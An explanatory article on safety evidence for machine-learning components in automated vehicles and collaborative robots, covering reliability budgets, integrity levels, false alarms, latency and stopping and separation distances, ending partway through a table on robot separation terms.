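# Machine learning in the control loops of connected automated vehicles and collaborative robots: reliability, response time and safety evidence

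## What does a learned component do inside a control loop?

Automated vehicles and industrial robots sense their surroundings, choose a movement and carry it out, many times a second. For decades engineers wrote the rules for each step by hand. Machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples, has since taken over much of the work, first recognising objects in camera images and later choosing the movement. A learned component is any part of such a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. The typical example is a neural network that detects people. The network is a very large formula, and training adjusts its numerical settings, called weights, until its answers fit the examples.

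Using such a network in a car or a robot differs from using it to sort photographs, because the machine's movement changes what its sensors record next. Engineers call a cycle of this kind a closed loop. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write it in three lines:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ)

uₖ = π(yₖ, rₖ)

The index k counts the cycles. The state x holds the relevant features of the scene, such as the positions and speeds of a car and a pedestrian. The sensors provide only a measurement y of that state, which includes noise v. A policy π turns the measurement and a goal r into a command u, such as a brake pressure, and the physics f combines the command with outside disturbances w to produce the next state. A wrong command in one cycle alters the measurement in the next, so small errors can compound. The safety constraint, g(xₖ, uₖ)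 ≤ 0, might require that the gap between bumper and pedestrian never closes. A learned component can be all of π, part of it, or an estimate of f.

### A pedestrian at a crossing, a worker at a robot

A car approaches a crossing as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. In the sensing stage, its cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) record the scene. In detection, a network marks a region of the image and labels it "pedestrian". Tracking links that detection to earlier ones so that the software can estimate her speed and direction, and prediction extends her path a few seconds ahead. Planning picks a trajectory that stops the car short of the crossing. Control turns the trajectory into brake and steering commands, and actuation carries them out. By the next cycle the car is slower, and the pedestrian may have noticed it and stepped back. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026),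 in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe essentially this sequence as the classical driving architecture, with a further step that locates the car on a map.

Each stage uses the output of the one before it, so a detection error can affect later stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three errors that a road-sign detector can make: missing the sign, putting it in the wrong place or giving it the wrong label. The same errors can happen with a pedestrian at the crossing. The planner may have no one to brake for if the detector misses the pedestrian, or may place them safely on the pavement if the detector gets their position wrong. If the detector labels the pedestrian as a post, the prediction stage will expect them to stay where they are.

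An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and lighting, in which it is meant to work. A system that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises is classed as Level 2 and is not an ADS. A Level 4 system drives within its ODD with no human to fall back on. A connected vehicle exchanges data by radio with other vehicles, roadside equipment or people. If a parked van hides a pedestrian, a message from a car on the far side could enter the control loop as an additional measurement.

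The second example is a robot arm that slows as a worker reaches in. *2.6.1 – Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance by Wang, Wang and colleagues from about 2021 on the University of York's site, describes a small working version. A camera above the robot records 30 images a second. In each image, a network called Mask R-CNN detects the worker and the arm and draws a box round each, and the software converts the corners of the boxes from pixels into positions in the workspace. A hand-written rule then classifies the situation as safe if the boxes do not overlap, potentially dangerous if they overlap by up to 10 pixels, and dangerous if they overlap by more. The system then slows the robot or warns the worker. Only the detector is learned, and the rule uses current positions without predicting where the hand is going.

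People often call such a machine a collaborative robot, but ISO 10218-2, the international standard for industrial robot applications, avoids the term. According to its British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), only an application can be collaborative, because the danger depends on the task as well as the arm. A robot that carries a hot metal bolt, for example, poses a different risk from one that carries a box of tissues. In a collaborative application, people and a moving robot share a workspace, with safeguards other than a fence. Those safeguards work through safety functions, which are functions whose failure can raise the risk of injury. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, lists several from the standard, including the emergency stop, the protective stop that a safety device triggers, and a reduced speed of no more than 250 millimetres per second. Each must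 meet a graded reliability requirement.

### Modules, end-to-end models and what is in use

The car at the crossing has a modular design. Each stage outputs a result that an engineer can inspect, such as a box or a predicted path, and if the car brakes late, engineers can use the log to find where the delay arose. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the weakness of this design is the long tail of rare situations, which never run out, so nobody can write a rule for each. An end-to-end model replaces the stages with one network that turns sensor data into steering and acceleration. Training passes the error in the final action back through every layer, so the network learns whatever internal description of the scene helps it drive. Developers typically first train it to copy human drivers, then refine it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical reward, on rare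 and dangerous cases that recordings of ordinary driving hardly contain.

Tesla took this route in 2024 with version 12 of Full Self-Driving, in which a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, contrasts this approach with the modular, sensor-heavy systems he attributes to most rivals.

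End-to-end and modular driving systems differ less than the marketing suggests. "End-to-end" describes how a system is trained and leaves its architecture open, as Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo trains end to end and keeps modules. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, and a slower vision-language model, which handles images and text together, for scenes that need interpretation. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, the slower model can prompt the car to turn round. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. Detection, prediction and planning are therefore all learned, but the network also produces explicit objects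 and road layout that engineers and a separate checking layer can inspect.

Waymo opposes pure end-to-end designs on the grounds that their failures are hard to explain. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), and a moving car can't start over after an error. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the alternative. But competitors that favour end-to-end networks also pair them with safety components. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in a diagram of the supposedly pure design of Wayve, a British developer. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a Level 2 car, NVIDIA uses an end-to-end network for the core driving and runs a conventional safety system in parallel. The survey *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular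 Architectures* (2026) finds no design best on every criterion, though it relies on a scoring checklist rather than tests of cars against one another.

Robots are at an earlier stage than vehicles. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, says learned vision is common for recognising, sorting and inspecting objects, but reinforcement learning for motion is still emerging in industry. The robotic counterpart of the end-to-end car is the vision-language-action model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes its three parts: an encoder that extracts features from images, a language-model backbone that combines them with an instruction, and a decoder that produces motor commands.

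*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at a Siemens factory in Erlangen that gives an idea of how ready these models are. The team adapted an existing model, π0.5, to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a box so that the lid closes. They collected 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours in all, and fixed the lighting and the positions of the bin and the box, in effect giving the robot a very narrow ODD. Human packers shake the bag so that its contents settle, but the team had to drop this step, partly because the model has no memory and could not handle the repetitive motion. Success rates still fell short of expectations. In 65% of the failed attempts under production-like conditions, some of the contents ended up on top of the product.

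*Cortex 2.0* (Aida, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the German firm Sereact, trained partly on data from the firm's working warehouse robots. Before each movement, a second network, called a world model, generates several possible futures. A third network scores each one as S = Δp − λρ + βd, where Δp is the predicted progress on the task, ρ is the predicted probability of a failure and d is the predicted probability of finishing it. The constants λ and β set the weights given to failure risk and task completion. The robot follows the future with the highest score. In Sereact's own comparison on four tasks, the system beat every other model tested and needed no human intervention.

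### Faults and insufficiencies

The car may fail to brake for the pedestrian because of a fault, which means that a part has stopped working as designed. For example, a camera cable may have come loose or a memory chip may have corrupted a number. The car may also fail to brake when every part works as designed but the network does not recognise a person carrying a mattress over her head. Engineers call this an insufficiency. Both problems can occur in the robot cell, where a frozen camera is a fault and a network's failure to pick out an arm in an unfamiliar sleeve is an insufficiency.

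Road vehicles have separate safety standards for faults and for inadequate performance. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is protection against harm from faults in electrical, electronic and software systems. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which is protection against harm from a system that has no fault but is not good enough for the situation. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) places uncertainty in machine-learning models under SOTIF, along with foreseeable misuse by people. An insufficiency can lie dormant for years until a triggering condition exposes it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light.

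The distinction between faults and insufficiencies matters because they need different remedies. A second computer running the same software will catch a failed chip, but if both computers run the same network on the same image, they will miss the same pedestrian. ISO 21448 therefore treats insufficiencies separately from faults, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the drawbacks of this approach. Engineers must keep two sets of documents consistent, and although ISO 21448 suggests dividing a vehicle's acceptable risk into performance targets for its components, it is vague about how to do so. The two categories can also overlap in practice. If the people who labelled the training images skipped children on scooters, the resulting blind spot looks like both a development mistake and a performance limit.

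### Why a trained network escapes code review

For conventional safety software, engineers specify what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and have reviewers read the code and testers check it against the requirement. They cannot write such a specification for a learned component that detects pedestrians, because nobody can completely describe in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers use machine learning. Paterson and colleagues explain that a data set replaces the detailed specification. Developers assume that some unknown function f gives the right label for every image, and they train a network h to approximate f from a finite list of examples. One high-definition frame contains more than six million values, so the examples cover a tiny share of the images that a car could encounter.

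Reading a neural network's code does not help much in understanding its decisions. The code consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a reviewer can confirm that it performs them correctly. But whether the result is "pedestrian" depends on the weights, which no one can read as statements about pedestrians. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) describe a change from explicit mathematical systems to implicit ones built from data in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*. They warn that the performance of implicit systems can drop quickly under distribution shift, when conditions differ from those in training. Some difference is normal in physical machines because sensors are noisy and vary from unit to unit, and technicians recalibrate them.

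### Doing the task and protecting people

How much a blind spot matters depends on the network's role. In the task role, the model does the work while something else protects people. The Siemens packing robot is an example. When π0.5 leaves a cable on top of the product, the box will not close, which is a nuisance, but the safety of anyone nearby should not depend on π0.5. Sereact's risk score also belongs to the task role, despite its name. It penalises hard impacts, compression and scraping as the robot handles goods, so a low score is not evidence that the arm's path is clear of people. In a Level 2 car, the supervising driver is part of the protection.

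In the protective role, the model itself provides the protection. If the detector of Wang and colleagues misses the worker, the rule has no second box to compare and the arm keeps its speed. Their design allows for position errors by widening the boxes by up to three times the calibration's standard deviation of 5 centimetres. It makes less allowance for uncertainty about whether anyone is there, because the software discards any detection with a confidence below a threshold such as 80%. At that threshold, the system ignores a worker detected with 75% confidence in one frame and relies on later frames to detect her. Wang and colleagues say that the method is not certified for industrial use and should not be a robot's only safety system.

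Learned components are attractive in the protective role because they can raise productivity. A light barrier stops the robot when anything breaks its curtain of beams, whether a person or a passing cart. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, is building a prototype that distinguishes people from automated vehicles, so that the robot can run faster when no person is near. Because this time saving relies on the network's label, a person labelled as a vehicle would lose the protection.

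The task and protection roles are harder to separate in driverless cars. Waymo's driving model has the task role, because a separate layer checks every trajectory it proposes against physical limits and traffic law. But Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes that layer as "AI-based", so part of the protection is learned too. Any check on a trajectory also needs to know where pedestrians are, and if the planner and the check rely on the same detector, one missed pedestrian makes both fail. The roles are easier to separate in a robot cell because a simple device can usually stop the arm without adding danger, whereas a car that stops suddenly on a motorway because of a misread sign may cause an accident.

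## How reliable must a learned component be?

A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image out of a hundred may be good enough for some vehicles but much too poor for others, depending on how often people step in front of the vehicle, how long each miss lasts and what else could prevent a collision. Engineers therefore start by deciding how much harm is tolerable. From that they calculate the maximum tolerable rate of each hazardous event, then divide that rate among the components.

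### From tolerable harm to a component's share

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for insufficiencies, includes a route of this kind. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, write its main step as

R = A / [P(E | H) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)]

A is the tolerable rate of harm, and R is the tolerable rate of a hazardous behaviour H that can lead to it. Suppose H is braking hard for no reason. P(E | H) is the probability that another car is close behind, P(C | E) the probability that its driver cannot avoid a collision, and P(S | C) the probability that the collision injures someone. If each were one in ten, the car could brake needlessly a thousand times for every injury that the target allows. R is accurate only if these probabilities are, and an automated car can change them by driving differently, for instance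 by spending more time in dense traffic.

Some hazardous behaviours also occur only when something triggers them. A car can fail to detect a pedestrian only when one is there, so the hourly rate of such failures is the number of encounters per hour multiplied by the probability of a miss in each encounter.

The allowance has to cover every cause of harm. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) treat the tolerable probability of a crash caused by faulty perception as a "risk budget". They divide it among patterns of error, such as losing sight of a stopped car or misjudging an oncoming one during a left turn. The shares together must not exceed the budget, and one is reserved for patterns that nobody has identified. To set the size of this reserve, they suggest using a US list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles,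 which leaves 0.6%. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers, which is doubtful.

### Yardsticks for "safe enough"

The calculation needs a number at the top, and there are several views about where to get it.

Waymo compares its cars with an average human driver, using a benchmark that it builds from police crash reports and mileage data. Across its cities, the benchmark for crashes with a serious injury or worse is 0.21 per million miles. It is 0.10 in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so a car with a rate of 0.2 would crash about half as often as the average driver in San Francisco but twice as often in Phoenix. The average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, which makes it a low standard. It doesn't separate crashes by who gets hurt, so a car could beat the average overall and still hit more cyclists.

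A competent and careful driver is a stricter standard. UN vehicle rules use it, and *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, refers to a "competent human driver". Crash statistics do not separate careful drivers from the rest, so engineers have to model such a driver and compare the system with the model one scenario at a time, which does not produce an overall crash rate. The comparison also gives little guidance on mistakes that careful people hardly ever make, such as braking for an object that does not exist.

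Positive risk balance requires a system to prevent more harm than it causes. ISO 21448 lists it as an acceptable rationale, along with three others: the system is at least as good as a comparable existing one, its makers have reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, or they have tied the risk limit to the lowest natural death rate in the population. Positive risk balance does not account for fairness. A system would pass if it saved a hundred car occupants but killed twenty pedestrians who would otherwise have lived.

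The car industry's standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Engineers apply this definition to each hazard separately, so a dangerous defect that would be easy to fix is unacceptable even if the system is safe on average. But the definition contains no number, so a company that adopts it has to take one from another benchmark. Companies usually use the average driver, because that benchmark is the easiest to measure. Matching the average driver works better as a minimum requirement than as proof that the remaining risks are reasonable.

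### A worked budget for missed pedestrians

If the tolerable rate of harm is Waymo's 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a car averaging 20 mph could have 4.2 such crashes per million hours, because it needs 50,000 hours to cover a million miles. A control loop that runs ten times a second completes 36,000 cycles an hour, so the tolerable rate is about 1.2 crashes per ten billion cycles.

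The per-cycle figure is misleading as a limit on the detector's error rate. By that standard, a detector that misses 5% of objects in each image would fall short by a factor of about 400 million. The figure treats every cycle as a separate chance of a serious crash, but in most cycles nobody is in the car's path. When somebody is, one missed image rarely matters, because the tracking software estimates the pedestrian's position from earlier images. Misses also come in runs, since whatever hides a pedestrian in one image usually hides her in the next.

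Counting encounters avoids these problems. Suppose that the car meets 0.1 dangerous encounters an hour, meaning situations in which it will seriously injure someone unless something prevents it. Suppose also that when the detector fails, the other barriers, such as a separate emergency brake, fail once in 100 times. Both inputs are illustrative and do not come from measurements. If p is the probability of a lasting miss, one long enough to cause the crash, then

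4.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour = 0.1 per hour × p × 0.01

and p is 0.0042. The same benchmark now allows a lasting miss in about 0.4% of encounters, which is a demanding target but no longer an absurd one. It is still too generous, because it spends the entire budget on missed detections. If they received a tenth of the budget, the limit would be 0.04%.

The 0.01 in this calculation is valid only if the barriers fail independently of the detector. They would not if, for example, the emergency brake relied on the same camera and low sun blinded it. If every lasting miss disables the other barriers too, the 0.01 becomes 1 and the crash rate rises a hundredfold, to 420 per million hours. If only one lasting miss in ten has a cause that also disables the barriers, they fail in about 11% of misses, and the crash rate is 46 per million hours, or eleven times the budget. This is why Betschinske and colleagues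 accept credit for redundancy only after an analysis of shared failure modes, including identical weaknesses in two channels.

### From an encounter to a single image

Developers usually measure a detector image by image, so they need to convert a target per encounter into a target per image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Pilots also look out for the signs, so the hazard counts as minor, and the detector is allowed to fail in 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The software examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If the misses are independent, a detector that misses the sign in 10% of images would fail to confirm only about one sign in 20,000, which is well within the target.

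The misses are not independent, as Pai acknowledges, because successive images of a sign look much alike and a network tends to produce similar outputs for similar images. In the worst case, a network that misses a sign once misses it in all 12 images. With the same 10% miss rate per image, the system then overlooks one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. Pai's answer is to use the independence assumption only to set the requirement, and to check the finished system on real image sequences. That is reasonable, but a detector can still meet the per-image requirement and overlook more signs than the target allows.

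Salay and colleagues analyse a similar case on the road, in which a car travelling at 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, using a lidar detector that runs ten times a second. The tracker drops an object only after nine consecutive misses. In the worst case, another five frames without braking make a crash unavoidable, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same figures for a camera-based detector.

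In tests, the lidar detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of ordinary frames and 4.5% of crowded ones. Only 67 frames were crowded, so Salay and colleagues allowed for a true miss rate of up to 11% in crowded scenes. Assuming that misses are independent, they calculate that at most about one approach in 10,000 contains 14 misses. Nearly 90% of that figure comes from the crowded scenes, where data were scarce.

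Salay and colleagues cautiously assume a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 metres, so a vehicle travelling at full speed makes 80 approaches an hour. An upper limit of one crash in 10,000 approaches is then 0.008 crashes an hour, or one every 125 hours. The true rate may be far lower, and many such crashes would injure nobody, but this limit is too loose to serve as evidence of safety.

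The independence assumption could also make the limit too low. As Salay and colleagues point out, a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 200 were of a kind the network never recognises, the automated car would have a lasting miss in 0.5% of its approaches to stopped cars, however well the network detected the others.

### Integrity levels and their failure rates

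Safety standards already grade how dependable a safety function must be, using what they call integrity levels. General industry uses the safety integrity level (SIL) of IEC 61508, carmakers use the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of ISO 26262, and machine builders use the performance level (PL) of ISO 13849-1. The table below combines the PL bands from *PL (Performance Level)*, a page by the sensor manufacturer Keyence, with the SIL and approximate ASIL rates from *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020). The ASIL entries are upper limits on the failure rate, so ASIL D corresponds to fewer than about one failure in 100 million hours.

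| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL | ASIL (approximate ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | – | D |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | B and C |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | A |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c | – |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b | – |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | a | – |

PL d, a common requirement for robots, means between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. A function at the weaker end of that band would fail dangerously about once in 114 years of continuous operation. The current edition of ISO 13849-1 renames this rate the "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour", a change that the German accident insurers' association DGUV says has no technical effect. SIL also has a second set of bands, in failures per use, for functions that a machine rarely uses.

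The required level depends on the danger. To assign an ASIL, engineers rate the severity of the possible injury from 1 to 3, the likelihood of being in the situation from 1 to 4, and the difficulty of controlling it from 1 to 3. In the standard's table, ratings that add up to ten give ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. A lower sum gives no ASIL, and ordinary quality management (QM) is considered enough.

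A learned component with a QM rating can still cause harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Its unintended activation gets only a QM rating, because the driver remains responsible. But if the perception software wrongly judges a road to be suitable, the driver may let go just when the car needs steering. The paper rates the possible injuries as severe, so ISO 21448 requires a further assessment of the remaining risk.

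For robots, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 allows more flexibility in choosing the level. Markus Bechtel, an engineer at the sensor maker SICK, explains in *More safety for humans and machines* (2025) that the previous edition often required PL d regardless of the robot or the task. Integrators now set a level for each safety function according to how severe an injury could be, how exposed people are to the danger, how probable the danger is and how likely people are to avoid it.

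### Do the bands apply to a neural network?

The hourly rates come from hardware engineering, where parts fail at random. *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* (2021), for example, applies the SIL limits to chips that plan a robot's movements. Random events can corrupt a stored bit in these chips. Engineers can estimate how often this will happen and add error-correcting memory until the rate falls below the limit.

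Software fails differently, because a program with a mistake in it fails every time it receives the input that exposes the mistake. Engineers call such failures systematic. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can measure them as if they were random, and that developers meet a SIL for software by using increasingly rigorous methods. On this view, SIL 2 sets how carefully developers must build a network and does not permit the network a certain number of errors. According to *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), some standards equate the levels with numerical failure rates and others do not.

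Other papers do set numerical limits. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) applies limits from IEC TS 62998-1, a specification for safety-related sensors, to learned components. At SIL 3, the component's output would have to be within the safe range with a probability of at least 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) likewise gives an image classifier a maximum failure rate, and notes that one failure in 10⁸ images is too many if the car's limit is one in 10⁹. That comparison has the same weakness as the per-cycle figure above, because it counts failures per image without separating out the errors that lead to harm.

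*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that engineers can assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to an AI system in the usual way, because hazard analysis already treats the controller as a black box. However, they may need different rules for judging whether the system has met that level.

Pai explains how a systematic failure can have a probability at all. A network whose weights no longer change always gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are systematic in Khlaaf's sense. But chance plays a part in which images reach it. The probability of an error is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the images that the network gets wrong:

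P(error) = Σ P(x), over every image x that the network gets wrong

This probability depends on the surroundings as much as on the network, so a distribution shift, such as a move from Phoenix to a snowy city, can raise it even if the network's weights stay the same. A chip's failure rate also depends on conditions, but engineers understand the effects of heat and radiation much better than they understand what causes a network to make errors. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) let the estimate vary during a drive. In their simulated line of vehicles, a statistical test compares images of traffic signs with the training data, and the estimated risk rises when they differ.

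Pai's argument justifies a numerical target for a learned component, but not one copied from the hourly bands. Suppose, for illustration, that a worker in a robot cell reaches into the robot's path 60 times an hour and that every lasting miss by the detector counts as a dangerous failure. To stay below the PL d ceiling of one in a million per hour, the detector must miss fewer than one reach in 60 million. If an independent device also protects the worker, the detector's target can be much looser, but engineers have to derive it from that cell.

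### Missed detections and false alarms

The targets so far concern people and objects that a detector misses, but a detector can also report things that are not there. A car may then brake for a shadow, which drivers call phantom braking, and a robot may stop for a jacket on a chair. Developers can trade one error for the other by changing the confidence threshold at which the detector reports a person. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of people missed but increases false alarms.

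Misses and false alarms need separate targets, partly because a detector can miss a pedestrian only during an encounter, which may be rare, but can raise a false alarm in any cycle. At 36,000 cycles an hour, a rate of one false alarm per million cycles means one about every 28 hours of driving. It therefore makes sense to set the target for misses per encounter and the target for false alarms per hour or per mile.

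False alarms can also injure people. ISO 21448 treats unintended braking as a separate hazard because a car behind may hit the braking vehicle or passengers may fall. In the standard's example of an automatic emergency brake, engineers divide the total distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance driven per collision. The brake may activate needlessly at most once in that distance. Betschinske and colleagues note that this limit is strict in that most needless braking causes no collision, but lenient in that such brakes cannot prevent every rear-end collision included in the figure.

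*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures false alarms and misses on different scales. For a false alarm, it multiplies the duration by the average braking required in response, which gives the total speed lost. For a miss, it calculates the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment to avoid a collision. In one recording, a phantom vehicle stayed about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The car would have braked only gently, but it would have lost 26 km/h in total, roughly twice the loss at which Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, counts a false activation. In another recording, the software missed a real vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds, and the braking needed peaked at a moderate 2.4 m/s².

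Kaul and colleagues' comparison of detection systems shows how a reduction in one kind of error can hide an increase in another. On one set of recordings, a system using lidar and cameras produced 3,440 episodes with phantom cars, against 36,239 for a lidar-only system, but it missed a real car in more episodes, 3,865 against 3,252. They tested each system at only one confidence threshold, so the ranking could change at another. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. They recommend the measures for finding cases worth examining, not for certifying a car.

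A detector can get a high combined score even if one of its misses leads to a collision. The F1 score, a common measure of detection quality, is high only if a detector has few misses and few false alarms. *EPSM* (2025) describes a case in which a car approaches an intersection and its software fails to detect a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout because the software detects nearly everything else.

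In a factory, a needless stop mainly reduces production, but it can also lead to a safety problem. SICK lists less downtime and the removal of incentives to manipulate protective devices among the benefits of better ones. Workers whose robot keeps stopping for no reason have a motive to cover or bypass a sensor, and a bypassed sensor no longer protects anyone. The safety requirements for a robot cell should therefore include a numerical limit on needless stops as well as one on failures to detect people.

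## How quickly must the loop respond?

A detector that finds a pedestrian half a second late can cause the same collision as one that never detects her. Latency is the time from an event in the world to the machine's physical response, or a stated part of that time. The tolerable delay depends on how fast the machine and the person are moving, how hard the machine can brake and how far apart they are.

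### Where the time goes

Delay begins before the neural network runs, while the camera exposes the image and transfers it to the computer. The network then processes the image, a step called inference, and the tracking software may need several matching detections before it confirms a pedestrian. Planning, actuation and stopping the machine then take more time. In a connected vehicle, radio messages also add delay.

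In *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) timed parts of this sequence on a robot running π0.5, the model from the Siemens packing trial. The camera timestamped each image 17.7 ms after capturing it, and the computer received the image 32.8 ms later. Inference took 61.6 ms on average, and the arm began to follow a command after another 15.3 ms. These delays add up to 127 ms, excluding data preparation, network transfers and queues. The team then cut the number of steps the model takes to generate a movement from ten to two, which reduced inference to 22.0 ms. This made inference 2.8 times as fast, but the total delay fell by only 31%, to 88 ms.

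On small machines, inference may account for little of the response time. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) describes a model car with a median delay of 59.5 ms from image to motor command, of which inference takes 2.5 ms.

Inference takes much longer in large driving models. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, timed driving models on one type of graphics card. Older networks took 63 to 85 ms per image, while vision-language-action models and world models took 0.49 to 4.1 seconds. The team also tested some of the models in a full-size car, where DriveVA, a world model, took 1.03 seconds for inference but 1.50 seconds from camera to finished plan, mainly because the software also had to convert images and pass them on. The car was typically following a plan based on an image 2.26 seconds old.

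Engineers can shorten these times considerably. *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up Alpamayo 1.5, a ten-billion-parameter driving model that writes out a short chain of reasoning before it chooses a path. The software reuses results from earlier images, drafts several words of the reasoning at once, skips some repeated calculations and stores the weights at lower precision. These changes cut the model's latency from 717 to 151 ms, and its predicted paths stayed about as accurate.

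General-purpose models are far slower. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four of them drove a Toyota Corolla around a cone course at walking to jogging pace, and only GPT-6 Astra finished.

| System | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on a robot (Wu and colleagues) | Image capture to first movement, measured parts only | 127 ms |
| Older driving networks (Huang and colleagues) | Inference | 63–85 ms |
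| Alpamayo 1.5 (Li and colleagues) | Model, before and after optimisation | 717 ms, 151 ms |
| DriveVA in a test car (Huang and colleagues) | Camera to finished plan | 1.50 s |
| General-purpose models in a Corolla (Ramabadran and colleagues) | Median time per command | 4.9–22.2 s |

None of these times includes tracking confirmation, which can take longer than inference. If a tracker requires three detections and the camera takes ten images a second, confirmation adds 200 ms after the first detection. At 30 images a second it adds 67 ms. Developers could accept the first detection instead, but the car would brake for more false alarms.

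### How far a car travels before it stops

During the reaction time t, the car keeps its speed v and covers a distance of vt. It then brakes with deceleration a and stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it covers another v²/2a. The total stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and decelerating at 6 m/s² takes 33 m to stop, and every 100 ms of reaction time adds 2 m. If Alpamayo's latency were the whole reaction time, the car would travel 14.3 m before it began braking with the original software, or 3.0 m with the optimised version.

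Suppose the car has just enough room to stop in front of a pedestrian but reacts 100 ms late. It still needs 2 m to stop when it reaches her, so it hits her at √(2 × 6 × 2) = 4.9 m/s, or about 18 km/h. If it reacts 300 ms late, it hits her at about 31 km/h.

The formula assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. A wet road that halves the deceleration doubles the braking distance to 67 m, but each 100 ms of delay still adds 2 m. Delay makes up a larger share of the stopping distance at low speed. A car at 5 m/s needs only 2.1 m to brake, so a one-second delay, which adds 5 m, more than triples its stopping distance.

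### How far a robot must stay from a person

Speed and separation monitoring, one of the modes of robot collaboration, slows or stops a robot so that it cannot reach a person while moving. The robot must respond before the gap shrinks below the protective separation distance, Sp. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

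Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

ISO 10218-2 now includes most of that specification, and its 2025 edition has a binding annex on the separation distance. In the example below, a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and then slows uniformly to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.80 m |
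| Sr | Distance the robot covers while reacting | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 m |
| Ss | Distance the robot covers while stopping | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensor's field before detection | Depends on the sensor |
| Zd | Uncertainty in the person's position | Depends on the sensor |
| Zr | Uncertainty in the robot's position | Depends on the robot |

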